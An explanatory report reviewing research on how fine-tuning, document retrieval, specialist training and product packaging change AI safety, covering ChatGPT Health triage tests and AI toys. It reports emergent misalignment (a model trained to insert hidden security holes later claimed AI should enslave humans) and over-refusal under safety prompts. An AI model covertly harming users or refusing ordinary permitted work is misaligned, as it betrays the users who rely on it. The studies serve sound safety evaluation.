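Fraser and colleagues helped narrow down the cause by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuning it on its own answers. The questions and training procedure were the same as before, but harm rose far less, and with Dolly the model was slightly safer after one epoch. So the main cause must be something in the content or style of the datasets' original answers, not the training procedure. This fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it. The control used only one small model, and training a model on its own answers teaches it little that a company would pay for.

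### Repairing a fine-tuned model with SafeLoRA

Hsu and colleagues built a repair method, SafeLoRA, on the assumption that safety has its own directions in the weights. It works on each adapted layer separately:

1. Subtract the layer's weights before chat and safety training from its weights afterwards. The difference, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, records how that training moved the layer.
2. Use V to build a projection matrix, C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by C keeps the part that lies along the directions in V and removes the rest.
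3. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual. This gives the layer an update ΔW, the product of the two thin matrices.
4. Calculate CΔW and its cosine similarity to ΔW, which is 1 if the two point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common.
5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The inverse in step 2 is slow to compute, so Hsu and colleagues also offer an approximation, VVᵀ divided by the size of V, which is about 250 times faster. The method needs no extra data or training, but it does need the weights from before and after the safety training, so a company that rents access to a model can't use it. V also contains everything else the model learned when it became a chatbot, so calling its directions "safety" is a simplification.

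In the original tests, SafeLoRA seemed to repair safety with almost no loss of quality. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca had raised its average harm score from 1.06 to 2.25, and SafeLoRA lowered it to 1.09 while the model's general helpfulness score went up. On a harmless summarising task, SafeLoRA also made Llama-2 safer with no loss of quality. Llama-3's harm score on that task barely fell, from 1.16 to 1.15, and the model lost 1.4 points of quality. Correcting more layers generally reduced quality further. Correcting about 11% of layers was a good compromise for Llama-2, while Llama-3 needed about 35%.

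Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA independently and got mixed results. For each model and task, they picked the most accurate version and the safest one.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 68.5% correct, 6.9% harmful | 67.8% correct, 3.2% harmful | 49.7% correct, 2.5% harmful |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 72.8% correct, 8.5% harmful | 79.1% correct, 6.9% harmful | 78.1% correct, 6.6% harmful |
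| Qwen 8B, science with reasoning | 77.7% correct, 5.7% harmful | 75.9% correct, 9.7% harmful | 67.8% correct, 6.6% harmful |

For Llama 8B, the most accurate version is a good trade-off because it halves the harm rate and loses less than one point of accuracy. The safest version loses another 18 points of accuracy and lowers the harm rate by less than one more point. Qwen 4B improved on both harm and accuracy, while Qwen 8B got worse on both. A company that applies SafeLoRA therefore still has to repeat its safety tests.

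Other repairs can make a model less safe. When Paramkusham mixed conversations from a public safety dataset into the training data, the share of requests that Gemma did not refuse rose by a further 16 percentage points on average. This is probably because most of the "safe" conversations were helpful answers rather than refusals, so they taught the model to comply.

### Narrow training with distant effects

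All of these tests measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found a different kind of change, which they call emergent misalignment. They first described it online in February 2025 and published an extended study in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to harmless open questions unrelated to code also changed, and sometimes included violent advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

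These models mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests, so a company that reran only a harmful-request test could miss the problem. Misaligned answers were more common when the questions resembled the training data, for example when the model had to answer in the form of code, and some models gave misaligned answers only to such questions.

It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial fine-tuning. Training on secure code, which is much closer to what a normal company does, did not make the model misaligned. Neither did training on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as for a lesson. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the examples matters, not just their content. Few companies would assemble thousands of examples of an assistant quietly harming its users. In one follow-up experiment that mixed secure and insecure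 code, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure.

The risk is more realistic where a company's data contain many errors that nobody has noticed. Other researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Most of that data came from language models, though. When one group trained a model on incorrect answers written by people, it became broadly misaligned, but its answers also tended to be incoherent, which a company would probably notice. Betley and colleagues add that their test questions may not predict harm in practical use. The experiments don't show that training on sound medical answers is likely to have this effect, but they give the medical company good reason to check its training data and to include some open-ended questions unrelated to medicine in its tests.

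Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but varied across questions. The original model's activations on a question partly predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. Such predictions might one day help companies choose what to retest, but they can't replace retesting.

### Adding documents without any training

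Safety results can also change when a model's weights stay the same. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without document retrieval and then with it. With retrieval, the models had to answer from the five most relevant paragraphs in the English Wikipedia, and eight of the eleven gave markedly more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

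Llama-3-8B produced 82% of its unsafe answers from sets of retrieved Wikipedia documents that contained no harmful answer. About 95% of the retrieved sets were safe in this sense. Sometimes the model misused harmless information, for instance by turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, although its instructions were to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is so unlike the situations in safety training that the refusals don't take effect.

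The eleven models included two large commercial ones. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the questions on its own and to 11.4% when it had safe documents. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.3% and 0.7%. The order of the models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same, so a developer's results may still help a company choose between models even when the rates no longer hold. Gemma-7B was an exception, because it looked safe with retrieval largely as a result of being bad at using documents. It also refused 22% of harmless questions.

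A later experiment supports only part of this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose which documents each model saw. Five open models answered 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Every model was least safe when the document contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 6% of the harmful questions with no documents and 41% with a document that contained the answer. With documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, three of the five models stayed at or below their original harm rate, one rose slightly and only Qwen rose clearly. All five models were safer with random documents than with none, so longer input can't be the whole explanation.

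The two studies may disagree partly because they defined a safe document differently. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judge models agreed, so some documents they counted as safe may have contained useful parts of an answer. This matters for a clinic because legitimate medical documents can contain dangerous answers. Guidelines on treating an overdose have to say which doses are harmful, and the original chat model might have withheld that information from a patient in crisis. A company that adds documents should test the model with them, including those that answer the most dangerous questions patients could ask. Neither study covers the clinic's ordinary work, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical and legal advice because what counts as harmful there depends so much on context.

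### Which models and languages the experiments cover

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used open models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Companies adapt models of this size because they are cheap to train and run, so the results are relevant to many real products, but they are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models. The newest model that Betley and colleagues report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 from 2025, showed stronger emergent misalignment than weaker models did, so results from small models may understate the risk in larger ones.

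Commercial models are also harder to study because the provider controls the training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's website, and it fulfilled fewer harmful requests afterwards. OpenAI's log showed that the company had checked the new model against its usage policies before enabling it, and there may have been other safeguards the researchers couldn't see. The result is encouraging for companies that fine-tune models this way, but it doesn't show what the training did to the model. When the fine-tuned model did comply, it sometimes wrote threats that the original had not.

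Providers' rules limit outside testing too. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety test, and the researchers had to drop those questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the terms of service.

Both Canadian fine-tuning studies, by Fraser and colleagues and by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, used only English and warn that results may differ in other languages. A clinic whose patients write in Spanish can't assume that fine-tuning will have the same effect in Spanish. In the fine-tuning experiments, harmful requests also mostly went to models without a product's filters, so the results don't show whether a filter would have stopped a bad answer.

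## Tests of specialist models and health products

Most of the models in the fine-tuning experiments existed only for the experiment. Other researchers test specialist models as their developers released them, or finished health products through a browser. Their results describe systems people use, but the causes are harder to identify because a released medical model may differ from the model it was built from in its training data, its training method and any extra safety training.

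### Unethical requests to medical models

General lists of harmful requests cover weapons and fraud better than malpractice. In 2024, Han and colleagues published MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests based on the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics, which cover matters such as honesty, confidentiality and the patient's welfare. According to Paramkusham, publicly available medical models often fell short of this standard. Later researchers used the same approach, but MedSafetyBench covers only written conversation.

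*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) applies the AMA principles to actions. It tests 72 language models, each controlling a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The robot has 11 skills, such as moving to a place, picking up an object, changing a patient's record and switching a machine on or off. The model receives an instruction and either refuses it or writes a command in a fixed format. After each command, a mock server confirms that the robot has obeyed, and the model can issue another.

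The test has 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, including privacy violations, theft of supplies and delays to emergency care. One instruction tells the robot to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the instructions but refused to write any for three categories, so the researchers used a smaller version of it for those. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, and the violation rate is the share in which it found a breach of at least one AMA principle. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 responses themselves, and their judgments broadly agreed with GPT-5.4's.

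The average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. That gap matters for repurposing because hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company may have to run a downloadable model on their own computers.

Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones, and Nakao and Takemoto compared each with its general counterpart. Medical training brought no significant overall gain in safety. The medical model's violation rate was lower in seven of the 14 pairs, and the average across all pairs was 3.4 percentage points lower. If medical training had no effect, a difference at least this consistent would arise about 45% of the time (p = 0.451).

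The average combines increases and decreases in safety. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. A hospital therefore can't tell from the label "medical" whether a model will refuse more or less than the original.

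The comparison can't show why UltraMedical improved, because the developers used different data and training methods. It may also understate the harm that medical training can do. Five of the six medical families include models built on Llama, and the Llama family already had an average violation rate of 80.7%, so some of its models had little room to get worse.

Some of the instructions are also ambiguous. The judge counts it as a violation if the robot follows an order to raise the oxygen supply on a life support machine, but a nurse might give the same order for good reason. Most model families had higher violation rates on device settings and emergency delays than on theft or smashing equipment. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the harmful intent is less obvious from the wording of orders about settings and delays. For some of these orders, checking who is asking might be better than refusing.

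The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, adding a reminder to be responsible to the system prompt and another after each instruction. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. To see whether models refused too much, the researchers also gave them 270 harmless instructions. MedGemma 4B refused 7.0% of these without the reminders and 96.3% with them, which would make the robot useless. Because a safety prompt that works with one model can make another refuse harmless instructions, a company that changes the model has to test its old prompts again.

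### Medical, legal and financial models

Law and finance have no widely used equivalent of MedSafetyBench, so Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote their own tests for *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2,000 candidate requests in each field, then filtered and labelled them by hand, leaving 201 legal and 142 financial requests. They used the test from MedSafetyBench for medicine, and the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, for general safety.

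The researchers ran these tests on five publicly available specialist models, three based on Llama 2 and two on Gemma 2. A classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or a successful attack. The table gives the share of successful attacks before they applied the repair method that their paper is mainly about.

| Original model | Field | General harmful requests | Harmful requests from the field |
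|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 21% | 71.8% |

Anyone who reran only the general test would have concluded that the first four models were still safe. After specialisation, they still refused general harmful requests, at least plain ones, but they helped with many harmful requests from their own fields. The gap for the medical Llama is too large to be due to chance, because no failures in 100 requests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, far below 28.8%.

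Chhabra and colleagues don't report scores for the original models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning weakened refusals of harmful medical requests. It may have done so while leaving other refusals intact, or the original Llama 2 may have fulfilled just as many of these requests and nobody had checked. A company adapting a model can find out by running the same field-specific test on both the original and the adapted model. If the original already fails, restoring its old behaviour won't be enough.

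On the same 142 requests, the financial model built on Llama failed about 12 times and the one built on Gemma about 102 times. The two had different developers, training data and original models, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap. The test is also small and comes from a single research group.

Safety filters, like general tests, can miss risks specific to one field. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), researchers at Bloomberg listed content risks specific to finance and ran existing open-source filters on examples from red-teaming. The filters missed most of the risks. A filter built to detect violence or hate speech may well let through a polite request for help misleading an investor.

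Paramkusham, who did test the original models, found mostly small increases. For Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the two models that had safety training, the share of general harmful requests they failed to refuse rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model, field and type of training data. The average change across all 12 was an increase of 3.3 percentage points. Inserting misleading statements into the training data made no consistent difference.

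The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful requests even before fine-tuning. Its score could hardly get worse, so a company that looked only at the change in score would have seen almost no difference and might have called the adaptation safe. Paramkusham's main tests also contain no set of harmful requests from medicine, law or finance, so they measure how much general safety the models kept but not whether the models were safe in their new fields.

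None of these harmful-request tests would detect a falsely reassuring answer to someone with worsening asthma who asks whether to go to hospital. The best-documented test for that kind of mistake was run on an OpenAI product.

### What OpenAI tested before launching ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, at first through a waitlist, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). OpenAI was repurposing its own technology. More than 230 million people a week already asked the general chatbot health questions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. The new product can also read a user's medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, and it keeps health conversations in a separate memory.

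OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care and doesn't replace it, and that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company's examples of everyday uses include understanding test results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance, but not deciding whether to go to an emergency department. Before the launch, however, physicians judged a closely related matter, whether the model's answers recommended seeing a clinician with the right urgency, among other things, as HIT Consultant (2026) reported. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries gave feedback on the answers more than 600,000 times over two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*.

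OpenAI also evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, its own test of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and emergency referral is one of the main themes. So OpenAI had tested the model's safety in the relevant field, which many developers of specialist models apparently don't do. But HealthBench grades only the model's answers, so it can't test other parts of the product, such as whether a warning banner appears on the user's screen.

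Medical Brief quoted a critic, Henman, who said it was unclear how OpenAI had trained the product, what guardrails it had and what warnings users would see.

### The Mount Sinai study

Two days after the launch, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing the product through its ordinary website. In February, *Nature Medicine* published their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

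The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four details: the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 scenarios, or 960 conversations.

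ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each scenario, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the correct level using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half the scenarios. The table covers the other half, which had only one correct level.

| Right advice | Conversations | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
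|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The product did best in the middle of the scale and worst at both ends. Sending a healthy person to a doctor wastes time and money, but failing to send a seriously ill person can be fatal. News reports that the product missed 52% of emergencies refer to the 51.6% in the bottom row.

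That row contains only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In one version, the patient had low oxygen, a weak peak flow (a measure of how fast someone can breathe out) and slightly raised carbon dioxide after 12 hours of wheezing. ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign. It then often gave reassurance because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

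During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 conversations right. Pooling these with the original 64 lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because each depends on the conditions the researchers chose. The results suggest that the product handles obvious emergencies well and is much less reliable when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

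The number of conversations also makes the study look larger than it is. One reviewer pointed out in the published peer review file that the 16 variants hardly changed most of the answers, so the researchers hadn't really tested the product 960 times. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important one. In borderline cases, a relative who played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly more than half of all changes in borderline cases were towards less urgent care.

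### The suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US helpline. In one scenario, the researchers saw the banner in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, although the patient's suicidal thoughts were the same in both versions.

They then tested seven scenarios with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, with 16 variants of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 conversations, and 10 of the 14 versions never triggered it. Adding laboratory results didn't always suppress the banner. In another scenario, it appeared in 7 of 16 conversations without the results and in all 16 with them.

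Mount Sinai quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that the alerts were inverted is weaker than the evidence that they were inconsistent. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 conversations in which the patient had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 in which the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, every banner came from a single scenario. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper also describes the suicidal thoughts in the scenario that produced the 23 banners as passive in the scenario's title and active in the table of results.

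The inconsistency is still serious, and only a test of the whole product could have revealed it. In the main study, ChatGPT Health's written advice in clear psychiatric cases lacked enough urgency in only 1 of 64 conversations. A researcher who tested only the model's answers might have concluded that it handled these patients safely and missed that the banner was unreliable.

### Disagreement over the missed emergencies

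All three reviewers eventually supported the paper, but two of them doubted that the prompts resembled real use. The prompts were tidy and clinical, told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and required it to answer with one letter from A to D even if it would normally have asked a question first. One reviewer added that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Another noted that OpenAI doesn't offer the product for diagnosis or treatment.

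In their replies, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the study was a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary use. They argued that testing emergencies was still reasonable because HealthBench includes emergency referral and the product doesn't turn away people with urgent symptoms. They also reasoned that real users give messier information, so the product would probably do no better in practice. However, they used only one prompt format and did not check whether another would change the results.

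In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave all 60 scenarios, without the variations, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in Australia. They used the original prompt and several other formats. In one, the patient wrote in everyday language and the model answered freely. In another, the patient's message was the same but the model had to reply with one letter. Two language models converted the free answers into the four levels of urgency.

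The next table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department in the four emergency scenarios. Each of the six models answered twice in each format. The ChatGPT Health figures come from the original study.

| Scenario | ChatGPT Health, original prompt (16 variants) | Six models, original prompt | Six models, everyday language, free answer | Six models, everyday language, one letter |
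|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The free-answer column uses the stricter of the two judges. Averaged over both judges, the six models missed 50% of emergencies when they answered freely. They missed 17% with the original prompt and 21% when they had to reply to the everyday message with one letter. The same models could therefore look safe or dangerous on the same cases, depending on the form of the answer.

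Most of the free-text answers scored as misses were less alarming than they look from the score. The advice was typically to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the wheezing came back. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges chose the latter. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't yet have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A real patient could have replied, and the exchange might have corrected a wrong first impression. The test didn't allow this, which weakens the argument that ChatGPT Health would do no better in ordinary use.

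Free answers can score better or worse than multiple-choice ones. In a smaller experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. Two other models showed a similar gap, while Anthropic's models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores performance. The researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment, in which free answers scored slightly worse overall.

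The criticism explains more about the benchmark than about ChatGPT Health. In the asthma case with measurements, all six general models chose the emergency department every time they saw the original prompt. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 variants, and it gave the wrong answer to the version that the other models got right. The requirement to answer with a letter can't explain this difference, because it applied to every model. According to the study log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most in the replication. The product's instructions or other settings may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, good results from other leading models were not evidence that ChatGPT Health would recognise this emergency.

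Part of the dispute is about medicine rather than AI. A physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that going to the emergency department was not the only defensible advice for the asthma patient. The three physicians in the original study thought it was, and guidelines supported them. A company adapting a model has to settle such questions with clinicians before it tests anything.

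### Retesting a product that keeps changing

For the original study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, then ran the textbook emergencies and extra suicide scenarios on 27 January. They warn that OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so the paper's results may not all describe the same version. Mount Sinai says the team plans to test later versions and to add children's health, medication safety and languages other than English.

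OpenAI has continued its own reviews, and *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have examined more than 700,000 answers. Among other things, they look for answers that should more directly encourage someone to seek care, which was the failure in the asthma case. The total shows how much reviewing has been done, but the share of emergencies that the current version misses would be more useful to a hospital or a patient.

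Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a better test for such products, in which the model may ask questions and the patient's replies follow a script written in advance. Testers could then give every version the same patient and score the advice at the end of the conversation instead of the first reply. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is how these systems perform in real-world triage, where human clinicians still do better.

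## Documented failures of repurposed systems

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Health at length before launching it. Many repurposed systems get far less testing, and nobody discovers their failures until a customer, journalist or campaigner tries the finished product. The best-documented cases are a teddy bear that ran on a leading chat model, an eating-disorder chatbot whose earlier version had done well in a clinical trial, and a cancer-treatment adviser developed from a system that had won a quiz show.

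### FoloToy's Kumma bear

OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general model and told the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. FoloToy, a Singapore company, nevertheless made GPT-4o the default model in Kumma, a $99 soft bear with a microphone and speaker. As far as is known, FoloToy didn't change the model's weights. It gave the model a new audience and a voice, and was responsible for adding safeguards suitable for children. Its website didn't claim that the bear had robust safeguards, and FoloToy doesn't seem to have published any safety tests done before the bear went on sale.

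*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how PIRG researchers bought four AI toys and tested three by talking to them. The fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The three they tested were Kumma, a wheeled robot called Miko 3, and Curio's Grok, a soft rocket unrelated to the AI model of the same name. The researchers set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, and tried the mature topics both early in a conversation and in conversations lasting 10 minutes to an hour.

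| Test | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find dangerous objects | Plastic bags only | Plastic bags and matches | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Mature topics, short chats | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult | Usually gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature topics, long chats | Kept to its limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed sex explicitly |

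Kumma's safeguards partly worked in short chats. When a researcher asked what cocaine was, the bear said it was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. One longer conversation began with the cartoon character Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date. The researcher then mentioned "kink", and Kumma explained the word, listed several kinds and asked which sounded most fun. In other conversations, the bear became more graphic and introduced sexual scenarios that the researcher hadn't mentioned.

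OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. A test that sends harmful requests in single-message conversations can't detect this problem, so a toy company could have seen good results for GPT-4o without learning how it would behave over an hour of play. Miko 3 largely avoided the risk because it treated almost every message as the start of a new conversation. Curio's Grok remembered earlier messages but still kept to its limits. Curio doesn't disclose which model Grok uses, but it names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so Grok may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, the safeguards that each toy company added probably explain much of the difference.

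Kumma gave one of its most widely reported answers, its most detailed instructions for lighting a match, while running on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, rather than on OpenAI's model. Buyers could switch the bear between models through a website. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists instructions for lighting a fire among the bear's failures but names only OpenAI as the supplier of its model. A company that lets customers choose the model has to test the product with every model it offers.

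The Miko 3 toy sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. This happened to several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to 5. The error came from the toy's speech recognition, so a text-based test of the language model would have missed it.

### Kumma's return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report came out, according to the news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told Gizmodo that the developer had violated its policies, which prohibit using its services to endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy halted sales and promised a safety audit of all its products. Its teddy bear was back on sale the following week, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*.

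A week is a short time to find the cause of such failures, fix them and test the fixes in long conversations. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the work as a focused internal audit. The company tightened its rules on topics and age-appropriate content and added safeguards in its cloud software, where users can't change them. The document doesn't give a failure rate from before or after these changes.

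It isn't even clear which model the relaunched bear used:

- eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* cites FoloToy's website as saying that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.
- Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found the words "powered by GPT-4o" on the company's website.
- Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among the options in the web portal where owners choose a model.

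Several of these may have been true at once, since the bear offered a choice of models and company websites are often out of date. In March 2026, PIRG reported that FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. PIRG couldn't establish how both could be true.

PIRG independently re-tested the bear after the relaunch and by mid-December 2025 had found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kink. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when the group tested the bear again in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. This is good evidence that the toy improved, including in long conversations, where it had failed worst.

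But the published accounts don't establish whether a new model, the new filters or both made the difference. FoloToy says its system-level rules govern child safety whichever model it uses. If so, PIRG's result should hold if the model changes again, but a filter that catches nearly everything harmful from one model may miss more from a model that answers differently. FoloToy would have to repeat the long conversations with the new model to find out whether the result still holds.

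### Other AI toys in 2026

AI toys other than Kumma have also given inappropriate answers. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that reviews media for families, judged 27% of the answers it got from AI toys to be inappropriate for children. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that the toys were Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Miko 3 had been one of the more cautious toys in PIRG's 2025 test. The two groups asked different questions and judged the answers differently, so a toy that behaves well in one test may not do so in another.

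PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 soft toy, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, just as the Kumma toy's had a year earlier.

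After PIRG first tested the bunny in December 2025, Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a rigorous review. FoloToy made a similar promise. A year later, one company's toy passed PIRG's test and the other's failed, so a company's announcement of a review is weak evidence that its product is now safe.

Two other toys, Curio's Grok and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The pet also took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode that its maker claims prevents this. No evaluation of a language model would reveal these problems, because the camera and microphone are part of the toy.

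Retailers reacted faster this time. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. They had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. On 3 December, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was withdrawing many AI toys and introducing strict checks on future ones. Amazon is thus demanding tests that neither the model's developer nor the toy's maker previously had to show anyone.

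### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Psychologists designed it with Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, to help prevent eating disorders. Originally, experts wrote the replies in advance, and the software selected from them as it led the user through a short course on body image.

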